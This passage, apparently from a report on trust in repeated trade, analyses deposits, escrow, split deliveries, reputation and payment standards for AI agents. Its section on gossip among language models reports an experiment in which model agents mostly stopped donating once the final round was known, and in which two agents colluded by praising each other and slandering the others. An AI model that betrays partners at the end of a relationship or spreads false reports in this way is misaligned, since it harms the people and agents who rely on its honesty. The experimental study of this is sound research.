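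| Chance of proof | Deposit needed if the supplier keeps the gain | Deposit needed if proof also cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 211 | 11 |
| 80% | 250 | 50 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 800 |

Better checks therefore allow a smaller deposit. In the previous section's example, a supplier could save 2 by shipping a weak part in week 52, and the buyer's test missed one weak part in five. Because a supplier that fails the test has to replace the part, any deposit above 0.5 makes shipping a weak part unprofitable on average.

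Deposits can also let users safely give software suppliers more access. In the earlier example, users could safely give a supplier access worth up to 10. A deposit of 15, with an 80% chance of proving a betrayal, raises that limit to 22. But users must hold the deposit long enough to discover a betrayal. The xz backdoor went unnoticed for 34 days, so a deposit that the supplier could withdraw after two weeks would not have been a deterrent.

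Disputes over quality are the main difficulty. If an honest supplier has a 5% chance of losing the deposit by mistake, only the difference between that chance and a cheater's chance of losing it deters cheating. The deposit in the first example then has to exceed 200/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 267, and an honest supplier loses about 13 of it on average. A small supplier may not be able to tie up the money, especially if it has many customers who each want a separate deposit.

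The buyer may also cheat. If it receives the deposit whenever it proves a fault, it could gain 267 by inventing one, and after the last delivery it no longer needs the supplier's goodwill. Sending forfeited deposits to a charity would remove this temptation, but an honest buyer would then get no compensation for bad parts.

### Held and deferred payment

Suppose the last delivery is priced at 300, and good parts cost the supplier 200 while weak ones cost 100. If the buyer pays in advance, the supplier makes 200 more by shipping nothing than by shipping good parts. If a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the parts, a supplier who ships nothing isn't paid.

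Weak parts remain a risk because the buyer may accept them. The supplier makes a profit of 100 on good parts. Weak parts cost the supplier 100 and bring in 300 only if the buyer fails to notice the difference, so they are more profitable on average only if the buyer would miss the fault more than two-thirds of the time. Held payment therefore protects the buyer well even when tests are rather poor, provided that the holder can settle disputes fairly. Otherwise the buyer can reject good parts and use them anyway.

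The operators of Evolution and Wall Street Market held the payments for thousands of deals at once, so they could take far more in their exit scams than any single seller could. Bitcoin users can reduce this danger with a payment that requires approval from any two of three people, usually the buyer, the seller and a referee. The referee can't take the money alone, but could still conspire with one of the others.

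Deferred payment turns the supplier's own earnings into a deposit. If the buyer holds back 5 from each weekly payment, it has 255 by the time of the fifty-second delivery, just above the 250 needed in the first example. The supplier doesn't have to find the money in advance, which helps small firms. But the supplier has almost nothing to lose in the first weeks, and at the end the buyer can gain 255 by keeping the deposit. Having an independent party hold the money removes that temptation, but both sides then have to trust that party.

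### Smaller deals and lasting identities

Small first deals expose a supplier that cheats right away, but they don't protect the buyer from betrayal in the last round unless the deals stay small. In Kerr and Cohen's simulations, sellers who waited for a large sale before cheating earned up to 225% of an honest seller's profit.

Splitting the last deal into parts better protects the buyer at the end of the relationship. If the supplier can gain 200 by cheating on one large delivery, it can gain only 20 on each of ten equal deliveries, as long as the buyer tests and pays for each one before the next arrives. A selfish supplier still has a reason to cheat on the last delivery, but a deposit of just over 25 is now enough to prevent this.

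Splitting a deal into n deliveries reduces the buyer's loss from a single betrayal from L to L/n, but each delivery adds a handling cost of c. If the buyer has no deposit and expects the supplier to cheat once, the total cost is lowest when n is about √(L/c). If L is 200 and c is 2, that means ten deliveries. Splitting fails when the parts are worthless without the last one, as with a machine that lacks its motor. It also fails for software access, because a hostile supplier may need only one update to steal everything.

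If future customers will recognise a supplier and learn how it treated the current one, the supplier still has business to lose in week 52, the last round of this contract. This incentive disappears if the supplier can cheat and then start again under a new name. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) describes this problem, as do other researchers.

A registration fee makes it more expensive to start again under a new identity. If the fee is 200, an honest seller who registers once and makes 100 sales pays 2 per sale, while a cheat who has to register again after every theft of 200 makes no profit. The fee may also keep out honest newcomers, and it does not stop someone who plans to steal more than 200 once and then retire.

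Owners can sometimes sell a trusted identity, which gives a departing seller a reason to protect its rating until the sale. It would not have this reason if the identity couldn't be sold. But the new owner may have bought the identity to cheat the customers who trust it, so customers should treat a change of ownership as the start of a new record.

### Gossip among language models

Agents in a market may also be able to punish betrayal without a central rating system. In Diplomacy, agents could themselves punish a player that broke an agreement with them. In the donation game that Zhu and colleagues used, partners never met again, so a betrayed agent could only warn others.

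Nine copies of a model played a game of 36 rounds. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that another agent gained 5. The recipient then published a message about the donor, choosing a tone from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent could read it. The experimenters told the agents to care only about their own score. In the open-ended version, the agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, though it stopped after 36 rounds. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which donors gave.

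| Model | Open end, no gossip | Open end, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |

Each pair of agents met only once, yet most models donated most of the time when there was gossip and no known final round. The donor would still meet other agents. When the agents knew that the game would end after round 36, six of the eight models donated in 2% of rounds or fewer, despite the gossip. Gossip can therefore protect the last delivery of a contract if the supplier will keep trading with others, but not if the supplier is closing its business.

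The agents tolerated some false gossip, including messages that praised a donor who had given nothing or condemned one who had been generous. In another test, two agents always refused to give, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the other agents still earned more than this pair because they compared the messages with their own experience.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply. Even with an explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. But a group of nine is very small. In a large market, an agent would have little experience of its own to check the gossip against, and a cheat could return under a new name.

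### Payment and identity standards for agents

Several standards introduced in 2025 let AI agents identify themselves and make payments, but they differ in how well they protect the last deal from betrayal. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. These records can help prove who ordered what and at what price, which raises the chance of winning a dispute, but they cannot prove that the goods were sound.

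x402, a standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent pay a website directly for each request, usually in digital dollars. The payments can be tiny, so an agent can split a large purchase into many small ones and stop after the first bad result. But a completed transfer is final, and an agent that pays for a large order this way has no card company to reverse the charge.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registers in which agents can list themselves, collect feedback and request independent checks of their work. It leaves payments and penalties to other systems. According to the proposal, someone could create many false identities to inflate an agent's reputation.

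A buyer's agent could combine such a register with a program on the same blockchain that holds the supplier's deposit and releases it under agreed conditions. No operator could steal the deposit unless the program had a flaw or gave someone special access. The program can confirm by itself that a digital file matches the one the buyer ordered, but someone has to test a shipment of metal parts and report the result, and that tester may also be dishonest.
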